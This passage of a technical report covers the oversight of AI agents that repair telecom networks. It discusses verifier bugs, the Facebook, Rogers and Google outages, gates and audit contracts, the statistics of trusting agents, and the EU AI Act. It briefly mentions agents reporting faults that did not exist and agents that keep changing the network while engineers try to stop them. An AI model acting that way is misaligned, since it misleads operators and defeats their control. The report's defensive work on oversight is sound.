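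The trend with model capability is the more worrying finding for operators, because replacing both the repair agent and its reviewer with better models should reduce the number of mistakes but may increase the share that neither catches.

### Bugs in network verifiers

Verifiers based on mathematics can have shared blind spots too, because everyone who uses the same tool also gets its bugs. Birkner, Brodmann and colleagues (2021), in *Metha*, looked for such bugs systematically. Their program, Metha, works as follows:

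1. It generates valid router configurations that cover every pair of the chosen features.
2. It gives each configuration to the verifier and to real router software in a virtual laboratory.
3. It compares the routing tables that the two produce.
4. If they differ, it removes settings one group at a time until only those that cause the difference remain.

Metha found 62 bugs in the tools Batfish, NV and C-BGP. The developers of Batfish and NV confirmed all 59 bugs found in their tools. Fifty-two of the 62 bugs were silent, meaning the tool gave a wrong answer without crashing or reporting an error.

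In one example, a network must keep a zone with critical equipment isolated from all other zones. Someone has left the filter for one zone off a router, so traffic from that zone can reach the critical equipment. The router also has an old, unused setting. Batfish interpreted that setting incorrectly and calculated that the router would discard the traffic, so it reported that the critical zone was isolated.

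Another bug could make the verifier report that a router is carrying no traffic when it still is. An agent that restarts only idle routers could then cause an outage by restarting it. If agents in all regions used the same verifier, they could all make this mistake on any router with the same setting.

The bugs show that a popular tool can give wrong answers for a long time without its users noticing. They date from 2021, and some developers were already using Metha's examples to fix them, so they are not evidence of the tools' present quality. Operators should avoid relying on one tool both to test an agent and to check its repairs, since a mistake the tool misses in the test will get past it again on the live network.

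### Facebook, October 2021: an audit tool with a bug

Facebook's data centres exchange traffic over a private worldwide network called the backbone. According to Facebook (2021), during routine maintenance on 4 October, a command meant to assess the backbone's spare capacity disconnected every data centre. An audit tool should have stopped the command, but a bug let it through.

An automatic protection then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites announce to the internet where its services can be found. A site that can't reach the data centres is designed to treat its own connection as faulty and stop these announcements. This is sensible when one site has a problem, because the others keep working. This time every site lost the backbone at once, so the same rule made them all stop. The servers at these sites were still running, but nobody could find them.

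Facebook's engineers couldn't reach the data centres over the normal network or the separate emergency access route. Many of their internal tools had failed too. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, where strict security slowed them down. It then restored services gradually, because a sudden return of traffic could have overloaded the electrical systems. In doing so, it used experience from drills in which it switches off whole regions.

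Facebook has not explained why the emergency route failed. Communications of the ACM reports that the exact command, the audit tool and its bug also remain uncertain, so outsiders can't judge whether a particular second check would have caught the mistake. But the command could disconnect the whole company, and Facebook describes no other check that could have stopped it.

### Rogers, July 2022: one rating that switched off several checks

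On 8 July 2022, the Canadian operator Rogers lost its mobile and fixed networks nationwide, cutting off more than 12 million customers. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for Canada's telecom regulator, traces the outage to the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade, when staff removed a filter from the routers that feed the core. Without it, those routers sent far more routing information than the core routers could process, and the core began failing within two minutes.

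Rogers had rated the whole upgrade as high-risk, but its risk algorithm took earlier successes into account and rated the sixth phase as low-risk after the previous phases went well. That single rating removed the need for extra scrutiny, senior approval and laboratory tests, so the three protections were not independent. The earlier phases had also involved different changes, so their success was weak evidence that removing a filter would be safe.

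Rogers had not configured a limit on how much routing information its core routers would accept. Such a limit could have prevented the failure regardless of the risk rating.

Rogers' management network, which engineers use to reach and repair equipment, ran over the same core that had failed. The operations centre had no backup connection from another company. Staff also relied on Rogers phones and internet service to communicate, so Rogers had to send them SIM cards from competing operators. Without the routers' error logs, engineers took about 14 hours to find the cause. Rogers had made several changes that night, and the team at first focused on the wrong part of the network.

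An agent would have had the same difficulty. If its model, verifier and route to the equipment all depended on the failed core, it could not have read a log or undone a change, however good its diagnosis was.

### Google Cloud, June 2025: separate copies with the same data

Google Cloud's Service Control system checks whether each request from a customer's software is authorised and within its limits. Every region runs its own copy with its own database, so in principle a fault in one region should not affect the others.

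Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a Google customer's status page that republished Google's incident report, explains why this separation failed. On 29 May 2025, Google began adding a new type of check to Service Control, one region at a time. The new code had a bug, but it ran only when a certain kind of policy existed. No such policy did, so every region passed without running the faulty code.

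On 12 June, someone added a policy of that kind with some fields left blank. Google had rolled out the code in stages, but the policy data that activated it was copied to all regions within seconds. Every copy of Service Control read the blank fields and crashed, restarted and crashed again.

Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and finished switching off the new check within 40. In some large regions, recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes because the restarting programs overloaded the database they all needed. The outage also disabled the page where Google reports outages, and Google posted its first public notice about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

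The telecom equivalent would be a policy update that reaches the verifiers in all 20 regions at once. Running the verifiers on separate servers protects against a server failure but does almost nothing against a bad rule, because every verifier receives the same update.

### The case for sharing a verifier

A shared verifier can be better than any of the separate ones it replaces. Engineers can concentrate their testing on it, and when they fix a bug, every region benefits. With 20 different verifiers, somebody has to find and fix each tool's bugs, keep 20 sets of data up to date and explain why the same repair passes in one region and fails in another. A small region may not have anyone who can do this work.

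In the earlier example, suppose concentrated testing cuts the shared verifier's chance of a blind spot from 1% to 0.1%. The expected loss falls from 0.2 regions to 0.02, which is a strong argument for sharing if each failed region does the same harm however many fail together. But if healthy regions can cover for up to two failed ones, the independent verifiers still do better, with an expected loss of 0.003 regions. To match them, the shared verifier would need a blind-spot chance of about 0.015%, roughly 1/65 of theirs.

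This comparison overstates the case for separate verifiers because it assumes they are independent. Twenty tools that read the same inventory and follow the same policy would behave more like one tool, but the operator would pay to maintain all 20. Many operators will do better with one good shared verifier, one check of a different kind, and a rule that no repair procedure starts in every region on the same night.

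### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks of different kinds on different data | Harm that one method or data source can't reveal | Gaps that the checks still share | More wrongful rejections |
| Seeded faults | Finding blind spots and measuring correlation | Harm that nobody thought to plant | Engineers' time |
| Staged verifier updates | A bad update reaching every region | Faults already present everywhere | Slower corrections |
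| A decided behaviour on failure | Confusion when the verifier is down | The risk of either blocking or not checking | Planning and drills |
| Separate management access | Losing the means of repair with the network | Harmful changes themselves | A second network to run and protect |

### Different methods, and known faults to test them

For the forty-site repair, a mathematical analysis could check the router's current settings, while a separate program measures traffic at the sites after the change. Because these checks use different methods and data, one wrong inventory entry is unlikely to cause errors in both. Two language models that read the same ticket would be a much weaker combination. Protections inside the equipment, such as the limit Rogers lacked, are also useful because they don't depend on any approval process.

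The operator also has to decide what happens when the checks disagree. Knight and Leveson describe two older systems that treated disagreement as a reason to stop. On the Airbus A310, the system controlling the wing slats and flaps disconnected if its two programs differed by too much for too long, and the crew used a backup procedure. On Swedish railways near Gothenburg, disagreement turned the signals red. A network operator could likewise hold the change and call an engineer. Stopping on disagreement doesn't help when both checks give the same wrong answer.

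Engineers can measure how often two checks miss the same fault by seeding changes they know are harmful and recording which ones each check approves. A barrier keeps these changes off the live network. Suppose two checks each miss 50 of 1,000 seeded changes. If their errors are independent, both should miss the same two or three. If both miss the same 26, the correlation is about 0.5, and the operator should replace one check with one that differs more from the other.

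The seeded changes need to come from real incidents and unusual equipment as well as from the engineers who wrote the rules, because those engineers may have forgotten the same cases when they wrote the tests. Good results are only partly reassuring, since all 27 of Knight and Leveson's programs passed 200 tests before the shared faults appeared.

### Updating the verifier in stages

The operator should treat any update to a verifier's code, policies or data as a change to the network, and apply it to a few regions first. After its outage, Google promised to roll out policy data gradually, leaving enough time to detect problems, and to keep new features off until engineers enable them region by region.

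Waiting helps only if something runs the new code in the meantime. In Google's case, a two-week wait revealed nothing because the faulty code never ran. Engineers should therefore send the first region test policies that activate the new code, including one with blank fields. They can also run the old and new verifiers side by side on the same proposed changes and investigate every difference in their results.

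If engineers discover that the verifier approves a dangerous command, rolling out the correction in stages over two weeks leaves most regions exposed for days. Temporarily blocking that command in all regions would be faster, and a block is simpler to test than a new version of the verifier. The operator still needs a quick way to remove the block in case it stops essential repairs.

### What to do when the verifier doesn't answer

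Google also promised to make Service Control fail open, so that a broken check no longer stops customers' requests. This may suit a check on usage limits, where a mistake lets somebody use too much. It would be a dangerous general rule for network changes, because an attacker could bypass the verifier by overloading it.

Whether to allow unchecked changes when the verifier is broken depends on the change. As with acting on an uncertain diagnosis, the operator has to weigh the delay it avoids against the harm it risks. Suppose 2% of changes are harmful, so that good ones outnumber them 49 to 1, and waiting for the verifier delays a good repair at 40 sites by 30 minutes, a loss of 1,200 site-minutes. Unchecked changes are then worthwhile only if a harmful one causes a loss of less than 49 × 1,200, or 58,800 site-minutes, which is about the same as losing 1,000 sites for an hour. Without a check,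 an agent might restart a single base station that already serves nobody, but it should not change a router that thousands of sites depend on.

This calculation uses averages, so the operator should lower the limit for changes that could affect many regions together. It could set the following rules in advance:

- The agent keeps reading and diagnosing, because this changes nothing.
- It may make small repairs from a fixed list if the equipment can reverse them by itself. A simple rule engine in each region checks the list without calling the shared verifier.
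- It holds everything else and asks an engineer to decide.
- When the verifier returns, it checks the changes that went ahead without it.

The held changes must not all start at once when the verifier returns. Google's programs overloaded their database this way when they restarted, and a queue of several hundred repairs could overload a verifier or disturb many sites at the same time. Each agent should wait a random time before retrying and check that each repair is still needed.

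If a network fault makes the verifier unreachable, an agent can't get approval for the repair that would reconnect it. An engineer must be able to approve and apply that repair without the verifier.

### A way in when the network is down

After its outage, Rogers built a management network physically and logically separate from the network that carries customers' traffic. It added connections from other companies to its operations centre and other critical sites, and gave its incident teams backup communications from other providers. Xona Partners recommend the same precautions to all operators.

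If an operator uses agents, separate access has to work not only for the routers but also for the system that issues credentials, the verifier, the logs and the program that reverses changes. If the agent's language model runs in a supplier's data centre, the agent also needs a path there that avoids the operator's core. Otherwise the operator should assume that it will lose its agents in a major outage, and keep enough engineers who can repair the network by hand.

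A backup can fail at the same time as the main network, as Facebook's emergency route did. The operator can test the backup by cutting a laboratory network off from its core, or by making the operations centre work over the backup connection for an hour. The operator should also check that the backup provider doesn't use the same cable or building as the main network.

Separate access also gives attackers another way in, so it needs its own strong controls, which slow recovery. Facebook's own security delayed its engineers, but the company still considers the daily protection worth a slower recovery from a rare event. An operator that carries emergency calls may decide differently and, for instance, keep authorised staff close to the most important sites.

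## How much evidence should an agent give before it gets more authority?

The evidence an agent needs depends on how much harm a repair could do. For small repairs that the equipment can reverse, an operator can gather useful evidence within months. For a repair that could disconnect a whole region, no realistic number of successes is enough, so the operator has to limit the possible damage or keep requiring an engineer's approval. Published research offers little help with this decision. A 2026 review covered 13 operational systems, and researchers had tested none of them through the full sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback.

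### What the published evidence covers

Bilal and colleagues asked whether the safeguards around agents become stronger as the agents gain authority. They searched research databases, conference proceedings and standards for work published from January 2020 to 28 August 2026, and kept some older work on subjects such as network verification. The search produced 4,886 records. After removing duplicates and irrelevant work, they kept 185 as evidence.

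Only 28 of the 185 sources evaluate a language model on network or IT operations. Another 95 cover operational techniques, such as configuration checkers, that may not involve a language model. Of the rest, 53 come from other fields and nine are standards or official guidance. The review separates these groups because a study showing that a configuration checker works does not show that an agent uses it safely.

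The 28 studies include 13 operational systems, and the rest are mostly benchmarks. Eight of the 13 only read data and diagnose. The other five propose changes or carry out limited ones, but four of those five studies took place in controlled test settings. No study followed a change from the agent's proposal through an independent check and execution to a complete rollback, and none independently assessed the rollback mechanism.

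Testing each part separately can miss failures that occur when the parts work together. Suppose a verifier rejects an agent's first plan, and the agent writes a second plan but keeps the rollback steps from the first. The agent, the verifier and the rollback program might each have passed their own tests, but the old steps would still fail to undo the new plan. STRATUS, the cloud-repair system that undoes failed attempts, comes closer than most to a full test, but it uses its own severity score to decide whether to keep a repair.

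Bilal and colleagues conclude that safeguards lag behind agents' abilities, but they present this as a judgement, not a statistical estimate. They did not have two people screen each record independently for their review. They also note that companies publish little about some of their internal systems. Operators may therefore have run fuller tests in private.

### Four steps of authority and the assurance contract

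The review divides agents into four steps according to what they may do. For each step, it proposes an "assurance contract" between the agent and the operator's systems:

| Step | Permitted tools | Required evidence | Gates | Rollout and audit | Budgets and success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Search, summarise, suggest queries | Observations with their source and age | Removal of secrets; citations | Record of queries | Few tool calls; few false citations |
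| Analyst | Also diagnostic tools | Competing explanations and checks for contradictions | Rules for stopping and escalating | Report that includes rejected explanations | Limited time; honest uncertainty |
| Planner-executor | Also draft changes and apply approved, safe ones | Exact change, preconditions, risk estimate, proof that rollback is ready | Policy and safety checks that the agent can't bypass | Staged rollout, rollback plan, signed record | Limits on time and risk; fast rollback |
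| Closed-loop controller | Continuous reading and changes within a narrow range | Constant monitoring and proof of recovery | Strict limits on actions; automatic rollback | Signed log and regular audits | Faster repair with few new faults |

Bilal and colleagues write the contract as C = (T, R, G, U, B), where the letters stand for the five columns after the step column. A repair satisfies the contract only if the agent used permitted tools, gathered all the required evidence, stayed within its budgets, passed the gates before every change, and followed the rollout and audit rules.

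The contract therefore covers how the agent worked as well as the result. If the contract required the agent to read the router's change log, and the agent restored the forty sites without reading it, the repair would count as a violation even though service was restored, because an agent that skips checks could be wrong next time. An agent that finds too little evidence and hands the case to an engineer can satisfy the contract without repairing anything.

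The contract is a proposal that Bilal and colleagues have not validated, and they offer no evidence that operators who use it have fewer outages. They also leave the hardest choices to the operator, such as how much evidence is enough and how much risk is acceptable. Their procedure for applying the contract does not specify how to handle several agents at once or a tool that fails partway through. It could also run forever if the agent kept producing empty plans that used none of its budget.

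### From replayed incidents to unattended repairs

An operator can start by replaying past incidents. Engineers give the agent the alarms, logs and settings from an old fault and compare its plan with the repair that worked. Replays can't harm the network, but they can make an agent look better than it is if it has already seen the answers. Bilal and colleagues recommend testing the agent on incidents that happened after the ones it learned from, and checking for near-duplicates, because the same alarms and repairs recur. A replay also can't show how the network would have responded to a different repair.

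Injecting faults into a laboratory network fills that gap, because the network reacts to what the agent does. The review gives an example with 20 harmful and 20 good trial changes. If the rollback triggers for 18 of the harmful changes and two of the good ones, it catches 90% of the harmful changes and needlessly reverses 10% of the good ones. Neither figure can be worked out from the overall rollback rate of 50%.

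Engineers can similarly test an agent's restraint by hiding evidence. In another of the review's examples, 50 incidents contain enough evidence for a diagnosis and 50 lack an essential source. An agent that stops or escalates in 42 of the incomplete cases and six of the complete ones is cautious in 84% of the cases that require it and 12% of those that don't.

The agent can then run alongside staff in what LeadDev, a publication for software engineering managers, describes as a shadow phase. It receives the same information as engineers but doesn't apply fixes. This exposes the agent to current faults and messy data. Engineers should write down their own conclusions before they see the agent's, because the agent's answer may influence theirs.

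Once the agent's plans are reliable, engineers can let it carry out repairs that they approve one at a time. The operator should record separately how often engineers accept, change, reject or override a proposal. A high acceptance rate may mean the plans are good, or that tired engineers have stopped reading them. The review found no long-term study centred on how people work with operational agents. An operator could test its own approvers by mixing in a few plans it knows are bad, with a barrier that keeps those plans off the live network.

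Unattended repair should begin with one kind of fault, on equipment that can reverse the change, at hours when an engineer is available. The agent can be at different stages for different repairs. For example, it might need no approval to restart a base station that serves nobody, need approval to change a VLAN list, and only observe repairs in the core.

### What to measure besides repair time

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
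|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | Changes that damaged working service, and separately those that a gate blocked | A low number may only mean that the gates caught the agent's mistakes |
| Wrong targets | Changes to equipment that had no fault | Nobody notices if service recovers for another reason |
| Failed rollbacks | Rollbacks that did not restore the earlier service in time | Few rollbacks may mean that bad changes went unnoticed |
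| Correct refusals | Cases the agent rightly left alone or handed over | An agent that refuses everything scores perfectly, so needless refusals count too |
| Repeat faults | Faults that return within, say, 30 days | The same cause may return as a different alarm |
| Repair time | Time from the start of the outage to confirmed recovery | The average falls if the agent takes only easy faults |

Bilal and colleagues advise against combining such measures into one score, because a faster average repair could hide a serious safety violation. They also ask for the counts behind each percentage. Finding no harmful repairs in 30,000 is much stronger evidence of safety than finding none in 30.

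### What 3,000 repairs without harm can show

Suppose each repair has the same probability p of causing harm, and repairs are independent of each other. The probability of n repairs without any harm is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n

If an agent makes 3,000 repairs without causing harm, the upper bound on its rate of harmful repairs is about 0.1%. At 250 repairs a night, which is about as many changes as Indosat makes, that rate would mean one harmful repair every four nights on average. The true rate may be much lower, but 3,000 repairs are too few to establish that.

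At that pace, 3,000 repairs take only 12 nights. An agent that averaged one harmful repair every four nights would be expected to cause three in that time, but it would have a 5% chance of causing none.

| Repairs without harm | 95% upper bound | Harm this still allows at 250 repairs a night |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 24 a night |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5 every two nights |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every four nights |
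| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every 40 nights |
| 274,000 | 0.001% | 1 a year |

An agent's record without harmful repairs has to last three times as long as the interval the operator wants to guarantee between them. For example, to show that an agent causes harm at most once a year, the operator needs three years without a harmful repair. One harmful repair among 3,000 would raise the upper bound on the rate of harmful repairs from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

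### Why a clean record can overstate safety

The calculation counts harmful repairs but doesn't include how much harm each one does. Suppose agent A disconnects one site for an hour in one repair out of 1,000, an average of 0.06 site-minutes per repair. Agent B disconnects 20,000 sites for ten hours in one repair out of 100,000, an average of 120 site-minutes per repair. Agent B does 2,000 times as much harm per repair on average, but it has a 97% chance of completing 3,000 repairs without an incident, compared with 5% for agent A.

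A record also covers only the conditions the agent has faced. If 2,940 of the 3,000 repairs were base-station restarts and 60 were changes to transport routers, the upper bound for router changes is about 5%. Repairs with a shared cause add less evidence than the same number of independent repairs. A hundred successful restarts after one power failure are closer to a single trial than to a hundred, and they are weak evidence of how the agent would handle a flood or a cyberattack.

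Model updates weaken the evidence further, because the agent built its record with the old model. A Deutsche Telekom executive expects new capabilities every six to nine months. If each one brings a new model and the count starts again, six months without harm would still be consistent with a rate of one harmful repair every two months. The operator can replay old incidents and laboratory faults on the new model before it goes live. This will catch some new mistakes, but it can't replace months of live repairs.

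Limits on scope do not have this weakness. An agent whose credentials reach only ten sites can't use them to disconnect 20,000, even if it turns out to be very unsafe. Operators should therefore widen an agent's scope much more slowly than its success rate alone would justify.

### What this means for NGMN's trust scores

NGMN proposes that each agent have a trust or performance score that changes with its behaviour. The score could include the accuracy of the agent's decisions, the share of its changes that succeed and its rate of false alarms. A separate reputation record would log what the agent committed to do and whether it did so. Agents with better scores would get more access and responsibility. An operator might first run a Level 4 system under human supervision, effectively at Level 3, and relax the supervision as trust grows.

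Gradual promotion is sensible, but a score based mainly on success rates could promote agent B above agent A. NGMN also wants an agent to keep one identity throughout its life, so if the operator replaced the agent's model, the agent would keep the reputation it earned with the old one. Each score should therefore apply to one version of the agent and one kind of repair.

NGMN's reputation scheme would also allow old results to count for less over time. This is useful if the agent has improved, but it can let an unsafe agent gain authority after a lucky run. Suppose an operator promotes any agent that completes 3,000 repairs in a row without harm, and restarts the count after each failure. An agent that causes harm in one repair out of 1,000 would eventually be promoted, after about 19,000 repairs on average, or 11 weeks at 250 repairs a night.

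Scores are more useful for withdrawing authority than for granting it. Suppose a safe agent causes harm once in 10,000 repairs and an unsafe one once in 100. A successful repair is only 1% more likely from the safe agent, so it barely helps the operator tell which one they have. A harmful repair is 100 times as likely from the unsafe agent, so one serious failure should be enough to suspend unattended repairs of that kind until engineers understand the failure.

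NGMN says the industry is still debating how to measure trust. It mentions the idea of a "driver's license" for agents and lists schemes for promoting agents among the tools operators still lack.

### TM Forum's work on proving what an agent did

None of these measures works without a reliable record of what each agent tried to do. TM Forum addresses this in a 2026 project called Zero-trust agents for Autonomous Networks. "Zero trust" means that systems check every request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. The project has four parts:

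- Identity: only approved agents can operate.
- Policy: software checks each action against the agent's limits.
- Observability: staff can follow an agent's behaviour across all the systems it uses.
- Evidence: the system keeps proof of critical actions for later audits.

The team demonstrated the approach at TM Forum's DTW Ignite event in 2026 by bringing agents into such an environment and checking their actions as they ran. The project won an award there, but TM Forum gives no figures for how many forbidden actions the system blocked or missed. The team is also drafting documents on how to govern agents, their policies and their connections to each other.

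An agent's behaviour can be verifiable and still be wrong. If an approved agent restarts the wrong router within its permissions, the system can prove exactly what happened, but customers still lose service. The project aims to move agents into "governed production in hours", which is plausible for setting up identities and policies, but collecting evidence that an agent repairs faults safely takes far longer. The project's records could make that evidence more trustworthy, since an operator could count blocked attempts and refusals as well as completed repairs.

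### Should an agent be the first to respond?

Boris Tane, a software engineer, wants agents to take over the first response to failures and is building a product to do this. He argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026) that companies limit alerts because each one may wake an engineer. An agent can investigate far more alerts, including weak signals that people ignore. It would fix what it can and call a person only for a new kind of problem, with the evidence already collected.

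Similar agents already work in less risky settings. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that responds first when the company's software builds and tests fail. One evening, a colleague reported that about 44 tests weren't running, and the agent found that they had disappeared when someone switched on a new feature that morning. Anthropic sells the model behind this agent, and missing software tests are much less urgent than a phone network outage.

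Tane suggests a two-week trial in which the company gives an agent read access and its noisiest alert. The agent posts its conclusion before any engineer looks, and staff count how often they find something it missed. This is a cheap and safe way to start, but it is weak evidence for letting the agent act. If the alert fires three times a day, the trial covers 42 alerts, and agreement on all of them would still be consistent with a disagreement rate of about 7%. Engineers also see the agent's answer before they reach their own, which makes them more likely to agree. And if the alert is almost always harmless, an agent that always reported "no problem" would do well.

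Investigating many more alerts would also send agents to more healthy equipment, where they have often reported faults that did not exist.

Lorin Hochstein (2026), who writes the blog Surfing Complexity, agrees in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* that agents will fix many problems. He worries about complex incidents that an agent tries to repair but can't handle. People who join later must then understand the original fault, the agent's failed repairs and whatever the agent is still doing. He can imagine engineers fighting agents that keep making changes. He expects better models to behave in more complex ways, which may make them harder for people to predict.

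Both could be right, because agents can shorten the average repair while lengthening the longest ones. Suppose an engineer repairs any fault in 30 minutes. An agent fixes 80% of faults in five minutes, and calls the engineer after 20 minutes if it fails. If its failed attempts double the engineer's work to 60 minutes, the remaining faults take 80 minutes in total. The average falls from 30 minutes to 20, but the faults the agent can't fix last almost three times as long as before.

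No published telecom case has yet matched Hochstein's scenario, but it is plausible because no agent tested in SREGym identified both causes of an overload. His warning is mainly about agents that can change the network. An operator can let an agent investigate almost any fault first and still require it to call an engineer after its first failed repair. The engineer should then be able to block all agents from making further changes to the affected equipment.

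### What the EU AI Act requires for critical digital infrastructure

The EU has delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) summarises draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026. Under the draft, a system falls into this high-risk category only if it meets three conditions:

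- It is meant to be a safety component.
- Its use concerns the management and operation of critical infrastructure, which includes critical digital infrastructure.
- The organisation using it has official status as a "critical entity" under a separate EU law.

Under the Act's recitals, a safety component must directly protect against physical harm. This includes a fire-alarm controller in a cloud data centre, but not systems that manage trouble tickets, optimise networks or predict load. Most remediation agents would therefore probably not count as safety components.

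Some cases are less clear. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the consequences of a malfunction can also make a system a safety component. An agent that controls a data centre's cooling could qualify on either ground. An agent that can interrupt emergency calls might endanger people without protecting any physical equipment, so its operator should get legal advice. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

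The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that requiring human approval does not take an agent out of the high-risk category. The Act exempts systems that only prepare information for a decision, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude systems that make a specific recommendation from that exemption. An agent that proposes an exact repair could not rely on it.

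If the Act classes an agent as high-risk, its provider must manage its risks throughout its life, document it, assess its conformity with the Act, and design it to keep logs, allow human oversight and be suitably accurate, robust and secure. The operator must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. The Act sets no minimum number of successful repairs or maximum rate of harmful ones, so the operator of even a high-risk agent would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

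High-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities that use such systems have until 2 August 2030 to comply. An operator that installs a high-risk agent in 2027 and gives it execute tools in 2028 could lose the exemption.

The category may also grow. In a report of 22 May 2026, the Commission noted proposals to add systems integral to the reliability and continuity of infrastructure, which would cover many remediation agents. It considered changes to the list premature, but it must review the list every year.
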